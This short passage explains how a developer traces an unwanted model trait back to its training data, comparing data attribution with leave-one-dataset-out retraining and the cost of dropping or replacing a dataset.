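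When a test finds an unwanted trait, the developer still has to find its cause. Data attribution could suggest candidates, but if the trait is spread thinly across a whole dataset, leaving out one dataset at a time and retraining is more practical. This identifies the dataset but not the sentences responsible, so the developer must either drop the dataset, losing everything else it taught, or replace it with new data on the same subject and test again.
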